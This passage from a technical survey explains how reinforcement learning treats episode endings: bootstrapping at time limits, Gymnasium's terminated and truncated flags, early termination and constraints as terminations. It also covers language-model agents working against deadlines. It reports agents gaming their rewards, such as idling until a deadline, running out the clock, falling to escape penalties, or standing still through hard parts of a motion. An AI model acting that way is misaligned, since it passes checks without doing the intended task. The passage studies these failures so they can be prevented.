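Such a bonus could also reward a model for doing nothing until the deadline approaches. *AgentTime* (2026) tests whether agents work for a requested length of time, and it records sleeping until the time is up as a separate outcome.

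### Language models that can see the time

Language-model agents can have trouble with a deadline even when they know it from the start. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes, with each message using up the time it would take to say aloud. With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, 4% of negotiations ended in a deal when the model learned the limit only at the start, compared with 32% when every message also gave the remaining time.

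The model could negotiate well enough under a turn limit, reaching a deal in at least 98% of negotiations when the maximum was five to nine turns. A vague reminder on every turn to act with urgency worked better than the exact countdown, so part of the model's difficulty was acting on the time left, not just knowing it.

The countdown produced a statistically significant improvement in five of ten model configurations, and some of the others almost never reached a deal under either condition. In a later set of runs, telling models to estimate the time themselves raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest's success rate from 1.7% to 35.7% but slightly lowered GPT-5-mini's. None of these models had been trained on the negotiation, so the experiment measures how they respond to a clock in their instructions and doesn't test the learning problem that Pardo and colleagues describe.

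A limit on the number of actions raises the same issue. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave web-search agents a fixed number of searches and page visits. Raising each limit from 30 to 100 barely changed how often an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro searched, from 13.8 times per question to 14.2. With the limit at 100, showing the agent its remaining budget after every action, along with brief advice on how to use it, raised its accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6%. With a limit of only 10, the agent that saw its budget scored 12.8%, about the same as the agent that didn't see its budget scored with a limit of 100.

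*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five leading models to predict their remaining resource needs during a task and to warn when they were unlikely to finish. Models that did better on the tasks were only somewhat better at judging their budgets, with a correlation of about 0.35. Some developers now build time tracking into the software that runs the agent. The system in *LemonHarness Technical Report* (2026) shows the model its elapsed and remaining time on every turn and, as time runs down, prompts it to move from exploring to implementing and then to checking.

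## When the time limit only cuts training short: bootstrapping at the cut-off

A designer may want a robot to walk for hours but train it in 20-second episodes, because frequent resets give it more varied experience. If the learning algorithm counts all reward after the time limit as zero, the robot learns the values of a task that ends after 20 seconds. Showing it a clock doesn't help, because it then learns that shorter task more exactly, including the dive at the end. The remedy is to change the learning target for the last step.

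### How large the error is

The target for the last action before the cut-off is r if the algorithm treats the cut-off as a termination, and r + γV(s′) if the algorithm treats it as a truncation.

Pardo and colleagues named the second method partial-episode bootstrapping and describe the first as a common mistake in tasks with no natural time limit. Pronovost and colleagues also bootstrap at emergency stops.

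Take the steady walker again, which earns 1 on every step and has a true value of 100 at γ = 0.99. If the algorithm counts only the rewards before the cut, the value shrinks as the cut approaches. The same happens in reverse if every step costs 1:

| Steps left before the cut | Reward of +1 per step | Reward of −1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99.3 | −99.3 |
| 100 | 63.4 | −63.4 |
| 10 | 9.6 | −9.6 |
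| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| True value, ignoring the cut | 100 | −100 |

When an algorithm treats the time limit as a real ending, positive rewards make the approaching limit look as bad as an approaching fall. If each step carries a penalty, the agent can instead gain by running out the clock. Suppose a robot loses 1 per step while it stands still and 2 per step while it climbs to a goal 60 steps away, where the task ends. Its total discounted loss is about 91 if it climbs and 100 if it stands still forever, so it should climb. If training stops after 100 steps and the algorithm counts that as the end, the loss from standing still falls to about 63, and the robot does better to wait. The minimum-time tasks of Vasan and colleagues prevented this by continuing the step penalties across resets.

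### Two goals and three agents

Pardo and colleagues show what the mistake does to behaviour in a small gridworld. Reaching the top-right corner earns 50 and reaching the bottom-left corner earns 20. Each move costs 1, and staying put costs nothing. Episodes start from a random cell and stop after three steps if the agent hasn't reached a goal. Q-learning at γ = 0.99 produced three different policies:

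| Agent | What it learned to do |
|---|---|
| Treats the limit as a termination and has no clock | head for the nearer goal, even without enough time to reach it |
| Treats the limit as a termination and observes the remaining time | head for the nearer goal if there is time, and otherwise stay put |
| Bootstraps at the limit | always head for the goal worth 50 |

The agent with the clock found the best policy for a three-step task, and the agent that bootstrapped found the best policy for a task without a limit. The agent that had no clock and did not bootstrap failed to solve either task.

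Its value estimates explain why. Away from the goals, about a third of its moves run into the limit, and the target for those moves is just the move's cost, −1. The average target for a move is therefore ⅔ × 0.99 = 0.66 times the next cell's value, minus 1. The large goal is worth 49 from the neighbouring cell but only 3.6 from six moves away. The small goal is worth 11.5 from two moves away, so an agent at those distances turns towards the small one. With bootstrapping, the large goal is worth 41.7 and the small one 17.8 from the same distances, so the agent turns towards the large one.

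### Short training and long tests

Pardo and colleagues then trained the simulated robots Hopper and Walker2D with PPO in short episodes and tested them for up to a million steps. They give the training limit as 300 steps when describing the experiment, but as 200 for Hopper in their introduction. The agents that bootstrapped at the limit did much better than those trained with standard PPO. With bootstrapping, a Hopper agent learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

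The learning curves for these robots plot discounted returns. At γ = 0.99, rewards after step 500 make up less than 1% of the return of a robot that earns a steady reward. The curves therefore mostly measure how well the robots move early in an episode, and the evidence that they can keep moving comes from the million-step run.

Another experiment used a task that never ends. A simulated ball has to push a cube to a target, and each success earns a reward of 1 and moves the target to a new place. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. The agent that bootstrapped at the cut-off reached far more targets per test than the one that did not. This is as expected, because an agent that treats step 50 as terminal has little incentive to control where the ball and cube are after the first success.

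### Old experience in a replay buffer

Many algorithms learn from random batches of past steps, which they store in a replay buffer. A mishandled time limit causes extra trouble for these algorithms, because the buffer keeps ordinary steps that were marked as final when the limit cut short an episode under an older policy.

Pardo and colleagues showed this by repeating a gridworld experiment by Zhang and Sutton (2017), in which each step gives a reward of −1 and episodes end at the goal or after 200 steps. Zhang and Sutton had found that a large buffer badly slowed Q-learning. When Pardo and colleagues bootstrapped at the limit, learning was much faster and buffer size made almost no difference, averaged over 30 runs.

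With a reward of −1 per step, reaching the goal and running out of time both produce a target of −1. Any cell where an aimless early episode timed out therefore looks as good as a cell next to the goal, and with a large replay buffer, the agent keeps training on these false successes long after it has stopped wandering.

### When the error is small

Reda and colleagues tested the same correction with TD3, which also learns from a replay buffer, over ten runs per robot. It significantly improved results, especially for two simulated robots, Ant, whose episodes often run to the 1,000-step limit, and HalfCheetah, whose episodes always do.

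Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) present the main contrary evidence in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* They trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots to measure the effect of over 50 design choices. Special handling of the time limit made no apparent difference. They attribute this to the limit's length, again 1,000 steps, and advise that long limits need no special handling.

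Their correction set the advantage of the last step to zero, whereas Pardo and colleagues propose bootstrapping from the next state. (The advantage measures how much better an action turned out than the agent's value estimate predicted.) Both methods keep the false zero out of the value targets, so the difference probably doesn't explain why their correction showed no effect.

A rough calculation supports their own explanation. Since a limit of T steps looks like a 1/T chance of ending on every step to an agent without a clock, treating it as a termination amounts to lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − 1/T). For an agent that earns a constant reward, the learned value is then the following share of the true one:

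| Time limit | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 34% | 5% |
| 100 steps | 50% | 9% |
| 300 steps | 75% | 23% |
| 1,000 steps | 91% | 50% |

With a time limit of 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, failing to bootstrap at the cut-off amounts to training at γ = 0.989, which will rarely change which action looks best. The error becomes serious when the time limit T is not much larger than 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead. Raising γ can therefore make a previously harmless limit ruin the value estimates.

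The length of the limit can't fully explain the difference in results, because Reda and colleagues also used 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, on versions of some of the same robots. Andrychowicz and colleagues studied only on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which learn from fresh data and then discard it. The replay buffer may account for the difference, but neither study tested this, and the two also used different simulators and scores. The case for bootstrapping is strong for short limits, for far-sighted agents and probably for agents that replay old data. Bootstrapping may make no visible difference for PPO with a limit of 1,000 steps.

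### From one flag to two

For years, the standard software made this mistake easy. In OpenAI's Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, the environment returned an observation, a reward, a flag called "done" and some extra information after each action. The flag meant only that the environment needed a reset. An entry in the extra information recorded whether the time limit was the cause, but many programmers didn't know about it. In July 2022, the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network) and found that only one handled time limits correctly.

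Version 0.26 of Gym replaced "done" with two flags, "terminated" and "truncated", and Gymnasium has kept them. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives the incorrect and correct ways to compute the target:

- incorrect: r + γ × (1 − done) × V(s′)
- correct: r + γ × (1 − terminated) × V(s′)

If a robot falls on the same step that time runs out, both flags are true. The correct formula then gives r, which is right because the fall would have ended the episode even without the time limit.

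The developers had considered packing the extra information into "done" itself, or replacing "done" with a discount factor that would be 0 at a termination, as in White's formulation. TensorFlow Agents, the source of the one correct tutorial, returns such a discount factor. One objection to both ideas was that old programs would have kept running without an error, so their authors would never have learned that they needed fixing. With the two flags, an old program stops working until someone edits it.

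Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* offers a quick fix that sets "done" to true if either the termination or the truncation flag is true. This is fine for deciding when to reset, but a program that still uses "done" in its target formula will again treat every time limit as a termination. The guide also gives a longer version that keeps the two cases separate.

Recent software mostly distinguishes truncations from failures. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping at time limits as standard practice for off-policy algorithms, which can learn from data collected by an older policy. In mjlab, a library for training simulated robots, the designer lists every condition that ends an episode and marks those that are truncations, according to mjlab's *Terminations*. Unmarked conditions count as failures, so a time limit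 is treated as a failure if the designer forgets to mark it.

### The observation lost at a reset

Even with the right flag, the algorithm can bootstrap only if it still has s′. Training software often runs many copies of an environment in parallel and resets each one automatically when its episode ends. The "next observation" it returns may then be the first observation of a new episode. If a steady walker's last state has a value of 100 and its starting pose only 60, bootstrapping from the starting pose gives a target of 60.4 instead of 100.

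Towers (2025), in *Deep Dive*, explains the three ways in which Gymnasium can handle this:

- In same-step mode, the environment resets at once and returns the new episode's first observation. It puts the old episode's last observation in a separate entry.
- In next-step mode, the usual default, it returns the last observation normally and resets on the following call. The training program has to leave that call out of its data, because it joins the end of one episode to the start of another.
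- In disabled mode, the training program does the resetting itself.

A program written for one mode won't work correctly with another, because the number of calls per episode differs. In version 1.1, some tools that rescale observations did not support same-step mode, because they would have missed the last observation, which was stored in a separate entry.

Losing the last observation matters more to an algorithm with a replay buffer. *Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) names mishandled time limits as one reason why SAC has lagged behind PPO on legged robots trained in thousands of parallel simulations. PPO uses its data immediately, so it can estimate the value at the cut once, when the episode stops. SAC may reuse the same step much later, after its value estimates and policy have changed, so a stored estimate would be out of date. Sabatini and colleagues therefore store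 the last observation before the reset and recompute its value at every reuse.

With this handling of time limits and several other changes, SAC matched PPO on seven legged robots, using reward functions that designers had written for PPO. The other changes affected how the robot explores and how many steps of reward each target includes, so we can't tell from this result how much the handling of time limits contributed.

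### Advantages across a cut

PPO usually judges an action by more than the next reward and the next state. It uses generalised advantage estimation, which also takes account of what happened on later steps:

δₜ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Aₜ = δₜ + γλAₜ₊₁

Here δₜ is the surprise on the current step, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the surprises on later steps count. The end of an episode affects both lines, as Zehnder (2026), in *rl-triton*, a library for computing such estimates quickly, spells out:

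| After this step | Value used for the next state | Advantage carried back from the next step |
|---|---|---|
| The episode continues | V(s′) | yes |
| Termination | 0 | no |
| Truncation | V of the last state before the reset | no |
| The batch of data stops in mid-episode | V(s′) | no |

At a truncation, the carry has to stop because the next step in the data belongs to another episode, but the value of the next state still counts. A single "done" flag is enough to stop the carry, but it doesn't distinguish truncation from termination, so the code can't use it to decide whether to include that value.

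For the steady walker, with a correct value estimate of 100, the TD error at a truncation should be 1 + 0.99 × 100 − 100 = 0. If the algorithm treats the cut-off as a termination, the TD error is 1 − 100 = −99. Generalized advantage estimation with λ = 0.95 spreads this error backwards, so an action ten steps earlier gets an advantage of about −54. PPO then makes the robot's last few strides less likely, although nothing was wrong with them. If the time limit falls at a different point in the stride each time, these errors act mostly as noise, which may be another reason why PPO still works despite the mistake.

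These errors are hard to find because they produce plausible numbers instead of a crash. At the edge of a batch, for example, a programmer can easily count V(s′) twice, once in the surprise and once in the carry. Zehnder therefore checks every calculation against a separate step-by-step version. Libraries also still differ in how well they support truncation. When Zehnder tested rl-triton against PufferLib 3.0, another fast training library, he could not compare how they handle truncations because PufferLib has a single "dones" flag and no way to supply a value at the cut.

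### When there is no estimate to bootstrap from

At the start of training, the agent has no useful value estimate for the last state. Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when pretraining a value network in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*. They first trained a policy to imitate an expert, then ran it and fitted the network to the returns it earned. A time limit would have made those returns too small in tasks that could have continued past it.

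Their solution was to let the episodes run past the normal limit until discounting made the rest negligible. If no reward is larger than r_max in size, stopping n steps after the normal limit changes the return of any earlier state by at most

γⁿ × r_max/(1 − γ)

With rewards of up to 1 and γ = 0.99, the true value can be as high as 100, and 459 extra steps keep the error below 1. At γ = 0.999, the same precision takes 6,905 extra steps, so the method adds many steps when γ is close to 1. Across 15 simulated tasks, Kernbach and colleagues found that the longer episodes reduced the number of steps needed to reach the target performance by 10.4%.

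A designer who has only recordings cannot run the episodes for longer. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (Wang, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) considers robot arms that keep retrying a task, such as inserting a peg, until they succeed or time runs out. The recordings show only whether the arm reached the goal. An arm that was about to succeed when time ran out therefore gets the same label as one that was stuck, and standard methods underestimate the policy's value.

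Their method first computes values for the states in successful episodes, based on the number of steps left before success. It then looks for similar states in the episodes that timed out, and treats an episode as a complete failure only if it finds none. For example, if an arm was holding the peg just above the hole when time ran out, and other episodes succeeded from that position, the method gives the unfinished episode credit for getting that far.

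In two simulated tasks and a cloth-folding task, Wang and colleagues found that these values followed the robot's progress more closely than those of standard methods. The approach depends on correctly judging which states are similar. A camera image of a jammed peg can look almost the same as one of a free peg, and the jammed attempt would then get undeserved credit.

### When the value beyond the cut is wrong

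Bootstrapping at the time limit replaces a wrong value of zero with an estimate, which can also be wrong. Suppose a robot always starts at the same end of a long corridor, observes its position and gets no further than the 100-metre mark before time runs out. It never acts from that mark, so experience never corrects the value there. If the agent stores its values in a table that starts at 0, that value stays 0, and bootstrapping has the same effect as treating the time limit as a termination. If the table starts at 200, the target for the last step is 1 + 0.99 × 200 = 199, about twice the true value for a robot that earns 1 per step, and the error spreads to the values of earlier positions. A neural network would estimate the value from similar positions, which works well if the corridor continues but badly if there is a staircase at 101 metres.

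Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs reliable predictions and recommend starting episodes from widely varied states. Some robots in the corridor would then start beyond the 100-metre mark and find the staircase. The problem is milder for a walking robot that observes only its posture and speed, because its posture when time runs out also occurs in the middle of many strides.

Tasks that never terminate, such as the cube-pushing task or HalfCheetah, need particular care because they lack the one value that is certainly right, which a fall or a reached goal provides in other tasks. Only discounting then limits how errors build up in the estimates. An error in V(s′) enters the target multiplied by γ, so it shrinks by just 1% with each step back at γ = 0.99, and not at all without discounting.

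A designer can also cut episodes off at states where the value estimates are good. Some training schemes start the agent close to the goal and move the starting point further away as it improves. Pardo and colleagues suggest stopping each episode as soon as the agent reaches a state it already knows well, and bootstrapping from there, so that it spends its time on the part of the route it hasn't learned.

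## Ending episodes early on purpose to shape behaviour

With early termination, the designer stops an episode because of something the agent has done, such as touching the ground with its head, straying from a recorded movement or driving into another car, whereas a training time limit stops it whatever the agent is doing. Early termination deprives the agent of the reward it could still have earned and leaves the training data with nothing from after the stop.

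A designer can have either effect without the other, because ending the reward and resetting the environment are separate operations:

| | Environment resets | Environment keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Later reward counts as zero | ordinary early termination | termination in the learning targets only |
| Later reward still counts | truncation, with bootstrapping | ordinary training |

### Falling characters and wasted data

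Designers had long ended episodes when the agent fell, but *DeepMimic* points out that they tended to mention this in passing and rarely measured its effect. Its simulated characters learn to copy a recorded clip, such as a walk or a backflip. An episode lasts up to 20 seconds and ends early if the torso or head touches the ground.

The lost reward matters here because joint angles make up 65% of the weight in the imitation reward, and a character can match many of them while lying down. Early termination removes the false optimum in which the character falls over and mimes the movement on the floor.

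Ending episodes early also changes the training data. Suppose an untrained character learning a backflip falls after one second and can't get up. If every episode runs for 20 seconds, 95% of the data comes from the character struggling on the ground, and its neural network uses most of its capacity on states that have little to do with a backflip. The paper compares this to training a classifier on examples that nearly all belong to the wrong class.

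*DeepMimic* tested early termination together with random starts, which begin each episode at a random moment of the clip. The scores run from 0 to 1, and the tests themselves ran without early termination:

| Movement | Random starts only | Early termination only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.974 | 0.981 | 0.980 |
| Backflip | 0.379 | 0.730 | 0.791 |
| Sideflip | 0.355 | 0.717 | 0.823 |
| Spinkick | 0.358 | 0.858 | 0.848 |

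With random starts, early termination more than doubled the scores for the three acrobatic movements and barely changed the score for walking. Most of these figures come from a single training run, but the gaps are large. The comparison can't show which of the two effects raised the scores, because switching off early termination removes both.

*Deep Whole-body Parkour* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of termination on the training data. Its humanoid starts from randomised positions, and training ends episodes where the starting position leaves it stuck in a physically impossible situation. The robot can do little to avoid a bad start, so the rule mainly filters the data. Without this rule, the robot still completed its movements, with slightly larger errors in its joint positions. *MIMIC-MJX* uses an even purer filter, resetting the environment when the simulator produces invalid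 numbers.

Early termination can also distort a test. *HIGenNTO* (2026) explains that if a test stops at the first failure, a policy that fails early is scored almost entirely on the easy opening of each movement. The paper therefore records when the policy fails and lets the simulation run to the end of the clip.

### Tightening the limit during training

A character or robot that copies a recorded motion can fail without falling, so many designers also end the episode when its pose strays too far from the recorded one. The limit is hard to choose because the learner can't meet a strict one early in training, but a loose one lets it copy the motion inaccurately even once it is skilled.

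Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, taught a humanoid robot to copy athletic movements such as a basketball player's jump shot. Early in training, the robot often failed at jumps and learned to stay on the ground to avoid the penalties for a bad landing. They therefore began by ending an episode only when the robot strayed more than 1.5 metres from the movement it was copying, and gradually reduced this limit to 0.3 metres.

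Suppose the recorded body jumps half a metre. A robot that stays on the floor is within the first limit, so the episode continues and the robot can practise balancing. Under the final limit, staying on the floor ends the episode whenever the recorded body jumps, but by then the robot should be able to attempt the jump.

The robot learned agile movements, but training also used random starts and a termination penalty with a weight of 200, twenty times that of any other penalty, so its success is weak evidence that the schedule itself helped. Other papers have still adopted the schedule. *From Language to Locomotion* (2025) starts from the same 1.5 metres. *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves some termination rules off at first and switches them on after a set number of training rounds. For some tasks, the count starts only once the robot can follow its reference movement.

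A fixed penalty like the one in *ASAP* may need retuning for every new task. *AGILE* (2026) instead bases the penalty for a bad ending on the agent's own value estimates. In a humanoid stand-up task, this led to fewer bad endings and less variation across five training runs than a hand-tuned penalty did.

Even fixed termination rules can produce something like a curriculum. In *Reference-Free Humanoid Skateboarding via Termination-Shaped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most episodes early in training ended because the robot's feet moved out of place on the board or its body twisted away from the direction of travel. As those failures became rarer, the board travelled further, and leaving the permitted area became the main failure in locomotion.

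That last rule may also have discouraged speed. Of the three training runs, the one with the highest reward and the longest episodes had the slowest board, at 0.19 metres per second. The fastest board moved at 0.36 metres per second, and its episodes ended at the boundary more than twice as often. Three runs are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that a faster rider reaches the edge sooner and so loses its future reward. In the Farama Foundation's documentation, leaving the permitted area is a truncation, and treating it that way would remove this penalty for speed.

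### Letting a fallen robot carry on

If every episode ends when the robot falls, it never practises getting up. This is harmless for an animated character but a problem for a real robot, which can't be reset in mid-air. *HumanX* (2026) therefore makes most of its terminations random, so that the policy sometimes has to continue from a bad state. *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026) instead gives the robot a fixed time to recover, ending the episode only after 150 consecutive steps (three seconds) of bad tracking. A single step of good tracking resets the count.

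*Stubborn* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches. The humanoid is in violation when its body is more than 25 centimetres from the recorded height or more than 90 degrees from the recorded orientation. Each step in violation ends the episode with a probability of 0.005, so a robot that stays down gets 200 more steps on average, or four seconds, which is roughly how long getting up takes.

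They pushed the simulated robot 40 times during a dance, hard enough to change its speed by 5 metres per second, and counted how often it returned to accurate tracking within 1,000 steps:

| Training rule | Recovered to within 15 cm | Recovered to within 25 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Without random endings | 55% | 62.5% |
| Random endings | 90% | 100% |
| Fixed window of 200 steps | 97.5% | 97.5% |

The fixed window looks as good as the random endings, but Yang and colleagues noticed that the robot sometimes stood still during a difficult part of the dance, then joined in again. Under the fixed window, the robot can spend 100 steps in violation without penalty, provided it is back within the limits before step 200. With random endings, the same 100 steps carry a 39% chance of ending the episode.

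Removing the tracking limits altogether, by setting the probability to 0, also encouraged evasion. The average error in body position rose from 48.9 to 56.3 millimetres, and the robot seemed to substitute easier movements for the recorded ones. Yet its joint angles were the most accurate of all the versions tested, so a designer who looked only at them would have picked the wrong policy. These results come from individual checkpoints, and the methods may have used different amounts of simulated experience.

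### Replacing penalties in a driving agent

Designers of driving agents often write a penalty for each kind of mistake. The reward in *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) has about ten terms. It deducts 20 for every step in the wrong lane and 500 for a collision, adds 200 for reaching the goal, and also accounts for progress, speed, heading and position in the lane. Ignoring discounting, 25 steps in the wrong lane lose as much reward as a collision, and the designer has to get every such trade-off right.

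*CaRL* (2025) replaces this with one source of reward, the share of the route the car completes. A major infraction, such as a collision, ends the episode. While the car breaks a softer rule, such as the speed limit, its reward for progress is multiplied by a factor below 1. No reward is negative, so the car can't gain by crashing.

Earlier driving agents also combined a simple reward with termination, but they succeeded only on roads without other traffic. *CaRL* attributes the difference to the number of samples averaged in each update. Raising this number from 256 to 1,024 greatly improved learning with the simple reward, which then outperformed the many-term reward of Roach, an earlier driving agent. Roach's reward did not benefit in the same way.

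The final *CaRL* model beat Roach by 42 points and another learned driver, Think2Drive, by 57 on a benchmark score that combines route completion with infractions. Those margins reflect differences between whole systems, so the comparison of the two rewards at different batch sizes is better evidence for the reward itself.

The implied penalty for a collision still depends on when it happens. Without discounting, a car that crashes 40% of the way along its route loses the reward for the remaining 60%, while one that crashes just before its destination loses almost none. A designer who considers both crashes equally bad would need to add an explicit penalty.

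### Ending the reward at the first violation

Some requirements are easier to state as limits than as rewards. A robot's motor might overheat above a certain torque, for example, and moving forward faster wouldn't make that acceptable. The goal of constrained reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest return among those that respect such limits. The usual methods learn extra value estimates or adjust penalty weights during training, which makes them more complicated than ordinary algorithms.

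In 2021, Sun, Xu and colleagues proposed a simpler method, the early-terminated Markov decision process (MDP, the standard mathematical description of an agent's task). The agent receives no further reward once it violates a constraint, whether or not the environment resets. They showed that the learned policy respects the constraints if the lowest possible reward is high enough, which a designer can ensure by adding a constant to every reward.

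This constant is a survival bonus. Like a failure penalty, it must be larger when a reckless policy can collect reward for longer before its first violation.

### Constraints as Terminations

*CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) reports that this strict rule failed on a four-legged robot with more than 60 constraints. Its alternative, Constraints as Terminations, replaces certain termination with a termination probability δ, between 0 and 1, that depends on the size of the violation.

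The simulation doesn't actually stop with probability δ. Since the agent maximises its expected return, the algorithm can multiply the current reward and everything after it by 1 − δ instead. The learning target becomes

(1 − δ) × (r + γV(s′))

The target has its ordinary value when δ = 0 and is zero when δ = 1. The robot keeps moving in both cases, so it can learn how to get back within its limits.

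For the steady walker, whose value is 100 at γ = 0.99, one violation with δ = 0.25 lowers the return to 75. Repeated violations reduce the return much more because the factors multiply. A δ of 0.05 on every step lowers the walker's value to 16, and a δ of 0.25 lowers it to about 3.

To compute δ, the algorithm works out a probability for each constraint i and takes the largest:

δ = maxᵢ [pᵢ × min(cᵢ/mᵢ, 1)]

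Here cᵢ is how far the robot exceeds the limit, or 0 if it doesn't. The scale mᵢ is a moving average of the largest violation in each recent batch of data, and pᵢ is the highest probability the designer allows for that constraint.

Suppose a joint applies 3.5 newton-metres of torque when its limit is 3. If the largest recent violations average 2 newton-metres and pᵢ is 0.25, then δ = 0.25 × 0.5/2 = 0.0625. Later in training, when the largest violations have shrunk to 0.5, the same excess gives the full 0.25, so the penalty for exceeding the limit doesn't fade as the robot improves.

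For hard constraints, pᵢ is 1 throughout training. Chane-Sane and colleagues used hard constraints to prevent collisions of the body or knees and excessive force on the feet. For soft constraints, which covered joint torques, joint speeds and walking style among other things, they raised pᵢ from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. This lets the robot explore freely at first and enforces the soft constraints most strongly once it can walk.

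The formula takes the largest probability, not the sum, so breaking five constraints at once is penalized no more than breaking only the worst of them. A robot already well over its torque limit therefore gains little by correcting a small error in its posture.

### Why strict termination taught the robot nothing

Chane-Sane and colleagues compared four methods on flat ground in simulation, with four training runs each. N-P3O is their version of an existing method that adds penalties for violations to PPO's objective.

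| Method | Total reward | Time with any joint over its torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints as Terminations | 682.9 | 0.5% |
| N-P3O | 593.2 | 8% |
| Every constraint hard | 0 | not applicable |
| Early-terminated MDP | 0 | not applicable |

They suggest that strict termination failed because an untrained robot is always violating at least one constraint. The learning target is then 0 whatever the robot does, so no action looks better than another. This would remain a problem even if the robot rarely broke any given constraint. If it broke each of 60 constraints independently on 5% of steps, fewer than one step in twenty would be free of violations.

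This can't be the whole explanation, because the version with only hard constraints still scaled δ by the size of the violation and also learned nothing. In that version, δ was probably too high. If the typical violation is half the recent maximum, δ is 0.5 on every step, and a walker that earns 1 per step has a value of about 1. Rewards after the current step then count for almost nothing, so the robot has little reason to learn a movement that pays off later.

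Sun and colleagues' result concerns the policy an agent should end up with, so neither failure contradicts it. A robot that never receives a nonzero target cannot find that policy.

Chane-Sane and colleagues tested three versions on the real robot, using stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as the robot, with 160 attempts per version. The standard version succeeded 79% of the time. When they kept the style constraints active on rough ground as well, success fell to 34%, since a robot can't climb a platform with its body level. A third version turned the task into a constraint, so that δ rose whenever the robot failed to follow its commanded speed. It succeeded 91% of the time, but exceeded the torque limits 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the standard version. It also tried to climb stairs sideways more readily than the standard version, which often made no attempt.

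*SoloParkour* (Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues, 2024) later extended the method to algorithms with a replay buffer and to a robot that learns from depth images. It rewarded only speed in the commanded direction, up to a cap, and used constraints for everything else. The robot cleared obstacles 1.5 times its own height.

### When a violation cancels a penalty

Multiplying a return by 1 − δ lowers it only if the return is positive. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem this creates when training a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to reach for targets under lunar gravity.

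Designers usually discourage waste with a penalty. The reward might be r⁺ − λψ, where r⁺ is the reward for the task, ψ is the power that the robot uses and λ sets the size of the penalty. Constraints as Terminations changes this to

(1 − δ)r⁺ − (1 − δ)λψ

The penalty shrinks by the same factor as the reward, and at δ = 1 it disappears. Power rises with joint torque and joint speed, both of which the constraints limit. The penalty therefore shrinks most when the robot is using the most power.

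A robot that earns 0.5 per step for its task and loses 0.8 for power has a net reward of −0.3 per step, so continuing forever is worth −30 at γ = 0.99. One violation with δ = 0.25 reduces the loss to 22.5, and breaking a hard constraint reduces it to zero. The robot therefore does best by breaking a hard constraint at once, just as a robot facing only losses does best by falling.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues fix this by making every term non-negative, so that a violation can only lower the return. They replace the penalty on power with a reward of e^(−ψ/μ), where ψ is the power the robot uses. This reward is 1 when the robot uses no power and 0.37 when it uses an amount μ. They treat jerky actions the same way and rescale a stability measure to between 0 and 1.

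The repair does less than they suggest. Their positive reward is also multiplied by 0 once δ reaches 1, so it leaves the robot just as indifferent to how much power it uses as the penalty they criticise for this. The repair does guarantee that the robot loses by getting into that situation, but adding a large enough constant to every reward would guarantee the same. Chane-Sane and colleagues had already assumed non-negative rewards in their derivation and noted that any reward with a lower bound could be treated similarly, but a designer who adds CaT to existing training code full of penalties could easily miss the assumption.

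The case for the trap rests on this algebra, because the lunar experiments varied the constraints but not the form of the reward. The experiments do show that the constraints shaped the robot's behaviour. In 5,000 test episodes, the robot broke no hard constraints and exceeded its knee torque limit 0.006% of the time, compared with 13.9% for a robot trained without soft constraints. The simulation continued after any violation, so early stopping can't have hidden any.

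The robot exceeded its speed limit of 0.25 metres per second 11.6% of the time. The furthest targets were 2.5 metres away and episodes lasted 10 seconds, so a robot that obeyed the limit could reach them only by moving at top speed for the whole episode. Going slightly too fast produces only a small δ, so breaking the limit was sometimes worth it, which soft constraints allow by design.

### Survival as the constraint

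These methods change the agent's objective, but it is not obvious which constrained problem they solve. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* answers this for a whole family of them. On each step, the agent continues with a probability α that depends on its state and action. The reward r becomes αr, and the discount factor γ becomes γα. Constraints as Terminations fits this form with α = 1 − δ.

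Discounting by γ is equivalent to a 1 − γ chance that everything stops after each step. The paper uses this to define a random stopping time, and the agent survives if it passes every continuation test up to and including that time. The constraint requires the probability of survival to be at least a chosen level ρ. If γ = 0.99 and the chance α of passing each test is also 0.99, the agent survives about 50% of the time.

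A standard way to enforce a constraint is to add it to the objective, multiplied by a Lagrange multiplier η. The paper proves that, for any fixed η, this is the same as adding η to the reward on every step. A survival bonus is therefore the constraint's multiplier, and raising it favours safer behaviour. If the reward has the form 1 − effort, the 1 is already a survival bonus, and the designer may not need to add another.

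In the experiments, α is e^(−λc), where c is the sum of all current violations and λ sets the severity. At λ = 0.2, a total violation of 1 gives α = 0.82 and a total of 5 gives 0.37. Unlike in Constraints as Terminations, every additional violation lowers the agent's return. The replay buffer stores the raw rewards and violations, so the algorithm can recompute α when λ changes.

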